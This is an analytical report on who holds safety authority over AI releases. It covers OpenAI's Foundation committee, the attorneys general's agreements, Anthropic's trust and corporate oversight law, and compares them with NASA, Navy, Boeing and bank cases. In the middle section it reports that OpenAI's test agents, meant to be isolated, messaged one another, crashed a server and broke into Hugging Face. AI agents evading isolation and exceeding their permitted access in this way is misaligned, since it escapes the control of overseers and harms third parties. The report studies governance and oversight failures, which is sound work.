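Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. A member who asks whether the company took too great a risk may therefore be questioning a plan they approved in another meeting. One advantage of the overlap is that these directors have heard the company's plans discussed. But Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is D'Angelo, whose company runs a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer.

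The attorneys general wanted a little more separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the condition that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, would not serve on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced the second such director in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined its board and the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. California's version of the condition refers to a "current" director, which read strictly means someone already on the board in 2025, but Christiano's appointment seems to meet the purpose of both versions.

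Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. In his personal statement, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also advises a US government centre that tests AI models, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

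If nobody has left the committee, three of its five members still have a vote on the company's board. One more outsider cannot win a vote alone, but he can ask technical questions that the lawyer, the general and the chief executive of Quora might not think of.

### What reaches the directors

Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and its members meet regularly with safety and security staff. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives any safety information the board gets. This access is of little use if the executives have not given the board the information either.

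The Hugging Face break-in shows how early the flow of information can stop. Not For Private Gain sets out the sequence from OpenAI's own reports and the press:

1. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, were exchanging messages. They did not grasp what this meant.
2. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
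3. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests three days later.
4. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and about a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. If no one did, they may not have been trying to hide anything, because people who think a problem is minor have no reason to report it to the board. The power to halt releases was also little help, since the model was still in testing. The committee can require other safeguards, but only for dangers it knows about.

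More staff might therefore help the committee more than a broader veto would. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have any dedicated staff. The committee could get staff through the memorandum, which requires the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement between them. However, most of that board's directors also sit on the company's board, and employees on loan might hesitate to embarrass the managers they will later return to.

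### The attorneys general

OpenAI's senior managers must meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must do so twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office advance notice before it materially changes the safety committee's authority. The memorandum lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense only to review major transactions, such as a change of control. It does not let those experts test a model. The attorney general acknowledged relying solely on information that OpenAI had supplied and vouched for.

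The agreements still have legal force. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor OpenAI quarterly and that she would "file a lawsuit if I have to". She expected California's attorney general to do the same.

A court could more easily address an attempt to abolish the committee's power than the committee's decision not to use it. If Heron's directors read the test results and allowed the release on 1 March, an attorney general who disagreed would have to show that they had breached a duty, perhaps by considering profits. That would be difficult if the minutes recorded only a discussion of safety.

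Officials without such an agreement can require even less. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions. According to The Next Web (2026), the company answered some but did not hand over the logs the members wanted. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a similar demand from 15 states. Such letters can embarrass a company, but officials may need a subpoena to get the logs.

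### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of them, eventually a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, left in 2024 to work for the US government.

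The trust does not normally vote on releases. If Heron were an Anthropic model and the trustees thought it unsafe, they could press the directors to stop it and replace some of them later. That could change the company's course over a few years but would rarely affect a launch next week. The exception is when comparisons with competitors play a major role in a Risk Report, in which case the trust shares approval with the board.

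The best-known criticism concerns how easily shareholders could remove the trust's powers. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024), the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not published the size of that majority or the trust agreement. If a few large investors could form that majority, the trustees might hesitate to anger them.

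Anthropic had justified this escape route by describing the trust as an experiment, and a company that gives outsiders control of its board may need a way to correct a mistake. It also designed the required majority to rise as the trust gained power. These are fair reasons to have an escape route, but they do not answer Stein-Perlman's question about how easily shareholders could use it. Large shareholders who dislike one another may be unable to act together, and outsiders cannot judge how likely that is without knowing the threshold and who holds the voting shares.

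Anthropic also differs from OpenAI in who can enforce its commitments. Anthropic's lawyers have explained that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but these are the parties the trust may need to restrain. At OpenAI, two elected officials can go to court.

### When shareholders can sue

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on a company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Any damages go to the company. Under a standard that goes back to the 1996 *Caremark* case, shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems or by consciously ignoring the warnings of the system they had. Poor judgement is not enough, and most of these suits fail.

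In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit over this duty proceed after a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company made little besides ice cream. According to the complaint, its board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes didn't show that the directors had heard about them. The company pointed out that it followed government rules and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for such a company and held that the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

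A lower Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers reported on it only when they saw fit. The court let this claim proceed, along with the claim that the directors had treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a warning. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Both courts ruled before any trial and had to assume the allegations were true.

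An AI developer's directors could hardly deny that dangerous models are mission critical. OpenAI's directors could point to the company's committee as good evidence that they set up a system of oversight. The standard is less useful against directors who listen and then make a reckless choice. If Heron's directors read that the filter fails against 3% of expert attacks, discussed it for ten minutes and approved the release, a court would probably treat this as a business judgement. Courts are also more willing to find a failure of oversight when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a lawful risk that turned out badly.

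In 2023, a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, extended the duty to officers in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. The defendant, David Fairhurst, had been the company's head of human resources. Laster held that officers must look for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company. An officer may also have to report an especially glaring danger in someone else's area. The case matters mainly for the rule it set, since the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors a few weeks later.

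Loyalty to one's department is therefore a poor legal excuse for silence. Heron's head of security has to report that one engineer could copy the weights, even if that delays the launch. If the head of sales learns from a customer that the filter is easy to fool, he may have to report it too, even though the filter is the safety department's responsibility. But the duty is only to report, so a head of safety who reports the danger and is overruled has probably met it. The law does not give him the authority to decide the matter.

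### Duties to publish and duties to assign power

| Rule | What it requires companies to publish or report | Who must have a role | Who can stop a release under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's memorandum with OpenAI | A yearly public report on the mission; notice of changes to the committee's authority | A committee of the non-profit's board, with a chair from outside the company's board | The committee |
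| EU code of practice and AI Act | Reports to the EU's AI Office, including on serious incidents | Overseers, risk owners, monitors and auditors | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; serious incidents | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | Nothing to the public | Directors and officers | Nobody new |

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed instructions on who should be responsible. It is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta has refused. A signatory can presume that it has allocated responsibility properly if it makes these assignments:

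1. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages severe risks.
2. The executives who run research or product are responsible for managing the risks that their work creates.
3. At least one executive who does not run research or product supports and monitors that work.
4. Someone such as a head of internal audit checks the whole system and assures the board that it is adequate.

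This would suit Heron's developer fairly well. Its head of research could not dismiss the break-ins as the safety department's problem, because managing that risk would be part of his own job. The head of safety would monitor him from outside research. Anthropic combined work that the code recommends separating when it made its chief science officer the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Under the code, it would have to give the monitoring role to someone else or justify its arrangement in another way. The code also calls for enough staff, money and computing power for each role. But it does not require the monitor's consent to a release, so a company could follow all four points and still let the chief executive decide alone.

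The AI Act gives more power to the regulator than to anyone in the company. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company knows its model was involved. OpenAI took about a week to learn this in the Hugging Face incident.

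California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews risks before a release and what internal governance it uses to carry out its commitments, but the company chooses who makes the decisions. The developer must also let employees report dangers anonymously and must share those reports with officers and directors every quarter, which gives the board a source of information besides the executives' briefings.

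A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small beside the $60 million that Heron's delay would cost, but shareholders could also cite the violation as a breach of law in an oversight suit. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, since fewer promises mean less risk of a violation. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has done this. The coalition considers the Frontier Governance Framework, the one that exposes OpenAI to SB 53's penalties, a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. It omits both the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging dangers and safeguards.

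The coalition's argument has a gap because the newer document refers readers to the older one on release decisions. A court might treat that reference as part of the promise or as background. Until a court rules, the advisory group's role is better supported by company policy than by law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the general approach of California's SB 53. The bill the legislature first passed would have made developers name senior staff responsible for compliance, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it closer to the California law. If a developer names someone, investigators know whom to question, but that person may not have had the authority to stop the release. Illinois relies on audits. An auditor might discover that Heron's test results never reached the safety committee, which a published procedure would not reveal, but an audit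 alone does not change who makes the decision.

The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to requiring a particular body. According to the Associated Press, the six companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A board committee could have a veto like the one at OpenAI, or only the right to be briefed, as Blue Bell's directors sometimes were about operations.

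## Has independent safety authority lasted in other hazardous industries?

The US Navy has kept independent authority over the safety of its submarines and reactors for decades, but NASA has found this much harder. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA set up a safety office that never gained the independence investigators had asked for. After Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA created a stronger technical authority, which a new administrator soon reorganised. At Boeing and the bank Credit Suisse, employees whose job was to restrain the business depended on it or deferred to it.

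| Case | Who could stop the work | Who paid and promoted them | What happened when they objected | Whether the arrangement lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | In practice, the maker of the boosters | The same company, which wanted NASA's business | Its managers overruled its engineers | No; NASA set up a new safety office |
| Columbia, 2003 | Shuttle managers; the safety office also signed before launch | Mostly the shuttle programme | Safety staff said little; managers refused other engineers' request for pictures | It had lasted since 1986, but without real independence |
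| Shuttle flight STS-121, 2006 | NASA's administrator | NASA headquarters | He heard the objections and approved the flight | Yes, in a reorganised form |
| Naval Reactors | Its director | The Navy and the Department of Energy | Leaders ask for minority opinions | Yes, since the 1950s |
| SUBSAFE (submarine certification) | The owners of the technical requirements and a separate verifier | The Navy, outside the programme under review | Programme managers cannot waive a requirement alone | Yes, since 1963 |
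| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing engineers acting for the regulator | Boeing | Some felt pressure, and important information did not reach the regulator | Yes, with new reporting lines |
| Credit Suisse, 2021 | Risk managers and committees | The bank | A client went on exceeding its limits | No; the bank overhauled it after a $5.5 billion loss |

### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past a seal on that flight. Thiokol's engineers feared that colder, harder rubber would seal the joint too slowly.

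NASA made the launch decision, but Thiokol had something close to a veto. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, told the company that evening that he would not launch against its advice. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony on how Thiokol gave that power up:

1. At 5.45 p.m., Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall by telephone. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought that Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme, should hear about it. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to escalate.
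2. At 8.45 p.m., Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F. Hardy was "appalled". Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a flight.
3. At about 10.30 p.m., Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised that they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".
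4. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. Nobody polled the engineers. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

A joint failed the next morning and all seven astronauts died.

Lund's explanation is more useful than the famous remark about hats. Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he testified, the company slipped into trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Boisjoly had admitted on the call that he could not quantify his concern. There had been too few cold flights for either side to prove its case, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof.

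Lund also had two conflicting roles, as the senior engineer in the room and as a vice president of a company whose customer was unhappy. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's comments had much effect on him. He had an obvious reason to deny it, but the commission could not observe his motives.

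At about 11.30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss the booster recovery ships and the ice on the launch pad, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-ring dispute was a matter for his own level of management and that his level had resolved it. NASA had restricted launches after a seal failed in 1985, and Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger without Aldrich or Aldrich's superior knowing.

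Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the company withdrew its recommendation against launching. NASA's managers told him that this was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified after the disaster that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. Hindsight may have influenced him, but he had little reason to invent a rule that would have stopped his own launch. Hardy had also promised to respect a refusal. Thiokol would probably have stopped the launch if it had kept to its recommendation for one more hour.

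### Why the next safety office was weak

The commission wanted NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA opened a safety office in July 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office's head could set policy and give advice but did not have direct authority over safety work, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on the programmes for money.

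In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, warned that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from activities they were supposed to oversee. It recommended funding them centrally, but NASA did not do so. A 1999 review also found that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

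Under NASA's system, a programme "bought" safety work from a field centre, so a programme with less money could buy less of it. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters' safety office at important points in the process. He also organised a safety review before each launch, so he was expected to independently assess his own activities. The shuttle programme's manager, who was responsible for overall safety, had one person on staff for safety.

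On Columbia's last flight, in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same problem 17 years earlier. The mission's senior managers had already concluded that foam was a maintenance issue, since shuttles had survived so many earlier strikes. The chair of the management team looked up the reasoning that had let an earlier mission fly after a foam strike and called it "lousy" in an email.

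The safety staff in these meetings had formal authority but little real authority, and they were largely silent. A veto would have been of little use to them because they had not formed an independent view. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that they could rubber-stamp the programme's analysis or try to win an argument against people who almost always had more information.

The board could not show that a better-funded safety office would have saved Columbia, because the office's staff might have made the same mistake about foam as everyone else. But outside reviewers had identified the office's dependence on programme money more than a decade before the accident, so the concern about funding is not only hindsight.

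### A technical authority and its reorganisation

The Columbia board made two recommendations about who should hold power. It wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle's entire safety organisation and its own resources. It also wanted a separate technical authority with these features:

- It would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them.
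- It would decide what counted as an abnormal event.
- It would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.
- Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

If waivers had been decided outside the programme, Mulloy could not have waived a launch restriction six times by himself. It also mattered who decided what counted as an anomaly, because his project had not classed O-ring erosion as one, so NASA's tracking system never flagged it. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

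NASA followed the recommendation quite closely at first. Its chief engineer gave authority to individual experts known as warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others for an engineering discipline. They did not report to programme managers, and headquarters paid for their work from a common pool. On questions of human safety they had the same standing as a programme manager, and headquarters settled disputes between the two. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (April 2005) listed this independently funded authority, meant to instil an engineering "conscience", among the changes NASA officials said they had made.

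Michael Griffin became administrator that same month. Within about a year he had begun to move technical authority from the warrant holders to the engineering departments at NASA's field centres. He also defined three separate duties: the technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe flight, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied. Their chains of command met only at the administrator's office. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes how the chief engineer delegates this authority directly to a centre's engineering director, and the safety chief to its safety director.

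There was a reasonable case for the reorganisation, because warrant holders were a thin network of individuals, whereas an engineering department has staff, laboratories and continuing knowledge of the hardware. But the people exercising the authority now worked more closely with the programmes they judged. Griffin kept the authority separate from the programme's chain of command, which the board had considered essential, but gave up the separate network that NASA had built to protect that separation. The board had also warned that cultures can survive reorganisations, so nobody could tell from the new organisation chart alone whether an engineer would speak up, or what would happen if one did.

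### Why two officials said no and did not appeal

In June 2006, NASA had to decide whether to launch the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. The danger was again foam, which covered 37 metal fittings on the external tank in blocks called ice-frost ramps. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds, but computer models indicated that a piece of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and do catastrophic damage if it hit the wrong place. A new ramp design had failed in a wind tunnel, so Griffin and his managers decided to fly with the old one while engineers worked on another.

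Engineers classed the risk as "probable/catastrophic", which made Discovery's flight the first shuttle flight with a system formally in the unacceptable category. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that this rating meant a catastrophe was probable over about 100 flights. NASA planned only about 17 more. If "probable" means an even chance over 100 flights, the risk was about 0.7% per flight and 11% over 17 flights.

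NASA's top managers sign a certificate of flight readiness before a launch. Before one shuttle launch, Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the certificate. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle," in a note that Spaceflight Now reproduced, and added that he did not intend to appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that NASA released the certificate so the public could read the objections before the launch.

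NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a combined engineering group from three NASA centres also considered the foam risk unacceptable. Others thought it fell just short of unacceptable, and Griffin did not believe the ramps belonged in that category.

O'Connor gave several reasons for not taking his objection further. The most important was that he considered the risk to the shuttle unacceptable but the risk to its crew acceptable, because even a badly damaged Discovery could have reached the International Space Station, where the astronauts could wait for rescue. Scolese accepted the decision on similar grounds. In a joint statement quoted in *NASA’s Chief Engineer, Safety Officer Weigh in on STS-121 Launch Decision*, they maintained that NASA should redesign the ramp before the mission but did not think the existing ramp threatened the crew's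 safe return.

O'Connor also had no one left to appeal to except the White House or Congress. A dissent would normally go to a higher-level review, but Griffin had attended this one and formally accepted the risk there. O'Connor had voted no partly to make sure that the decision reached the highest possible level. It had, and he saw no need to "lie down in the flame trench or throw my badge down".

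Griffin later described the episode differently. In NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013), he calls it an appeal that came to him because people at lower levels could not agree, and he offers it as evidence that the system worked. The accounts can be reconciled, because the two officials took their objection to Griffin and then declined to contest his answer.

Their reasoning had a weakness, because the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. There was no time to change them. O'Connor told reporters that NASA would need "a big discussion" before launching it. The crew's safe haven therefore depended partly on NASA either accepting the same risk again or finding another way to bring them home, such as Russian Soyuz capsules.

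Griffin acknowledged that the schedule mattered. The government planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and he wanted to finish the space station first. He said he was accepting a risk to the programme and would not wish to continue it after another major accident. Somebody had to weigh the station against the shuttle, and Griffin did so openly, as his own decision. If O'Connor or Scolese had held a veto, Discovery would presumably have waited for a new ramp, leaving less time to complete the station.

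Discovery flew in July and landed safely. That is weak evidence about who was right, since with a risk of 0.7% it would have landed safely more than 99 times in 100. The objectors' later careers are more informative. O'Connor remained head of safety until 2011, and Scolese became NASA's acting administrator in 2009. On paper, Thiokol had come closer to a veto in 1986 than either man did in 2006, but in 2006, unlike in 1986, the person who made the decision knew who disagreed and why.

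### Reactors and submarines

Naval Reactors, the Navy's reactor programme, has kept its authority for much longer. Its director serves for at least eight years, far longer than most naval postings, and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. A 1982 presidential order established this arrangement, and Congress later made it law. An admiral who dislikes one of the director's decisions therefore cannot easily wait for a replacement, and neither department can quietly reorganise the programme alone.

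The director's office controls research, design, construction, testing, training and disposal. The fleet operates the ships within limits that Naval Reactors sets. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees, managers have to examine the proposal critically themselves. The programme also records the reason for every technical requirement, so a later manager is less likely to drop one because nobody remembers its purpose.

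Naval Reactors can refuse to run a reactor, but it also designs the reactor and has to make it work. The programme is independent of the fleet's schedules and budgets, but its safety specialists are not separate from its engineers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board stressed that the Navy had not handed safety to a separate oversight office. The programme is therefore good evidence for separating the people who set requirements from those who must meet deadlines, and weaker evidence for putting safety in its own department.

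By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. That is an impressive record, but it is too short to rule out rare accidents. With no accidents in n independent trials, the highest accident rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Treating each reactor-year as one trial, that is one accident in about 1,800 reactor-years. The true rate may be far lower, but this record alone is not enough to establish that.

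In April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people on board. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure that a submarine's hull stays watertight and that the crew can recover from flooding. The Navy restricted each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it had recertified the boat.

A programme manager who wants to relax a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from both the organisation that owns the technical requirements and the one that verifies compliance, so waivers are rare. At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle programme controlled both its engineering and its safety checks. The SUBSAFE organisations are also relatively insulated from budget pressure, so a manager who is over budget cannot save money by paying for fewer inspections.

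Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. The Navy had not yet certified the Scorpion under SUBSAFE, so no certified submarine has been lost. Submarine design, training and other things also improved, so the programme does not explain the whole change. Its checks also do not catch everything. A metallurgist at a foundry that supplied the Navy falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls from 1985 to 2017, and the Navy's inspectors did not notice for decades.

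After the Columbia accident, a House committee examined both Navy programmes as models for NASA, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. It also heard from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. Rockets verified this way failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The gap suggests that independent verification may help, though the two groups of rockets may also have differed in design, age and budget.

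### Boeing's certifying engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets selected employees of manufacturers approve some of the work on its behalf. A Boeing engineer with this authority represents the FAA while on Boeing's payroll. In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its inquiry into the 737 MAX, the model whose two crashes later led to a court case against Boeing's directors.

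The committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these engineers. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Unhappy engineers may have been more likely to answer. Even so, a system that relies on engineers to stand up to their employer has a serious problem if more than a quarter of respondents are afraid to report pressure from that employer.

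The committee also examined a 2012 simulator test of 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the engineers with delegated authority knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. The software was later central to both crashes.

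Outside regulation did not fully solve the problem either. The committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, even though the specialists' bonuses did not depend on Boeing. One case concerned protecting the aircraft's rudder cables from engine debris.

Congress ordered a further review by a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024. By then Boeing had changed the reporting lines so that the certifying engineers answered to managers in the certification organisation instead of those running aircraft programmes. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect an engineer's salary and ranking for furloughs (temporary lay-offs).

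### Risk officers at banks

Banking, unlike the other cases, has many similar companies with different arrangements. Many banks have a chief risk officer, who is supposed to keep traders and lenders from taking excessive risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied 72 large US bank holding companies. They built an index from factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was.

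Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it. Higher-scoring banks were also less risky and more profitable over the whole period from 1995 to 2010. The measure of pay is useful because it reflects the risk officer's standing, which a list of formal powers would miss. A risk officer who earns a tenth of what the head of trading earns may find it hard to win an argument with that person.

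Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid looked more directly at reporting lines in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional governance measures, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

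Neither study proves that changing a reporting line makes a bank safer. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so the board's caution could be mistaken for the officer's effect. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this, but their data did not come from a randomized experiment. Share returns are also a limited measure of safety because they leave out losses to taxpayers and depositors.

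The Credit Suisse case shows that a risk function achieves little if nobody uses it. Archegos, a client that had made huge bets on a few shares, defaulted in March 2021, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion. That was more than 300 times the roughly $16 million it had earned from Archegos in 2020. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the board and published its report in July 2021.

Archegos repeatedly exceeded Credit Suisse's risk limits, and risk staff noticed. A senior committee discussed the client in September 2020 but not again until March 2021, weeks before the default. Meanwhile, the business unit was asking Archegos for more collateral, and Archegos kept postponing the discussion. One risk manager inside the unit had previously handled the bank's sales relationship with Archegos.

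Paul, Weiss found no fraud at Credit Suisse. People in both the business and the separate risk department had the information they needed but did not act on it with any urgency. A different reporting line might have helped the risk manager who used to work in sales, but it would not explain why the separate department was so slow to act. Independence makes it possible for people to object, but too few people at the bank did.

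### How far the comparisons go

Official inquiries mostly study disasters, so these cases are a skewed sample. If a company ignored its safety staff and nothing went wrong, no commission would investigate. Investigators also know the outcome, so an email that looked like one worry among hundreds at the time can later look like an obvious warning. The Columbia board chose organisations with excellent records as its good examples and looked for what they had in common, but did not check how many unsuccessful organisations had the same features. The bank studies are less vulnerable to this selection problem because they include banks that did well and banks that did badly.

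The Navy also benefited from fairly stable technology. Engineers know what it means for a hull to be watertight, and a requirement written in the 1960s can still make sense on a new submarine. AI developers often cannot say which test result would show that a model is safe, and the tests may be out of date within months. The space shuttle is a closer comparison to AI. NASA treated it as a routine vehicle when it was still experimental, and in both lost flights, engineers were arguing about conditions their data did not cover.

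Outside institutions also kept some of these arrangements in place. Congress wrote the naval director's position into law, bank supervisors can order changes to risk controls, and an airliner cannot carry passengers without the FAA's certificate. AI developers mostly have no such outside check, apart from the European Commission's powers over models sold in the EU. Without one, the chief executive or the board can usually undo any independence they have granted.

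The Navy also had no competitors. Keeping a submarine in port for six weeks costs money, but the Navy does not lose the crew to a rival. Boeing's position was much more like an AI developer's. It rushed to develop the 737 MAX because Airbus was already selling a more efficient aircraft, and the Boeing engineers who certified the plane felt that pressure even though they formally represented the regulator.

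## Who has prevailed when safety objections met release dates at AI developers?

In the best-documented disputes before July 2026, OpenAI usually went ahead despite warnings or a missing approval. After its models broke into Hugging Face that month, the company slowed work on one model and decided not to release another. No public source shows which person or body made those two decisions. Most of the evidence is about OpenAI because a trial, a state lawsuit and several public departures have exposed its disagreements, but other developers may have just as many.

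| Dispute | Who objected | Who decided | Rule | What followed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nobody beforehand; staff afterwards | Microsoft ran the test | A joint safety board had to approve | The test went ahead without approval | Several consistent accounts |
| Exemption for a new model, 2023 | OpenAI's technology chief questioned it | Not established | The same | Not established | Sworn testimony from one person |
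| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Ordinary release process | Release, then withdrawal within days | OpenAI's own admission |
| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Two employees | Unnamed executives | No published rule | Tests continued; the break-in followed | Emails seen by a newspaper; anonymous staff |
| Astra, August 2026 | Not known | Not disclosed | Preparedness Framework | Slower work, then release in September | Company statements |
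| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI researchers, by one report | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No release | Company statements and press |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Nobody known inside the company | The board has to approve changes | Amendment process | Anthropic dropped the promise | Published reasons, but no record of the debate |

### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

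Before OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor. This board reviewed new models before release and was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

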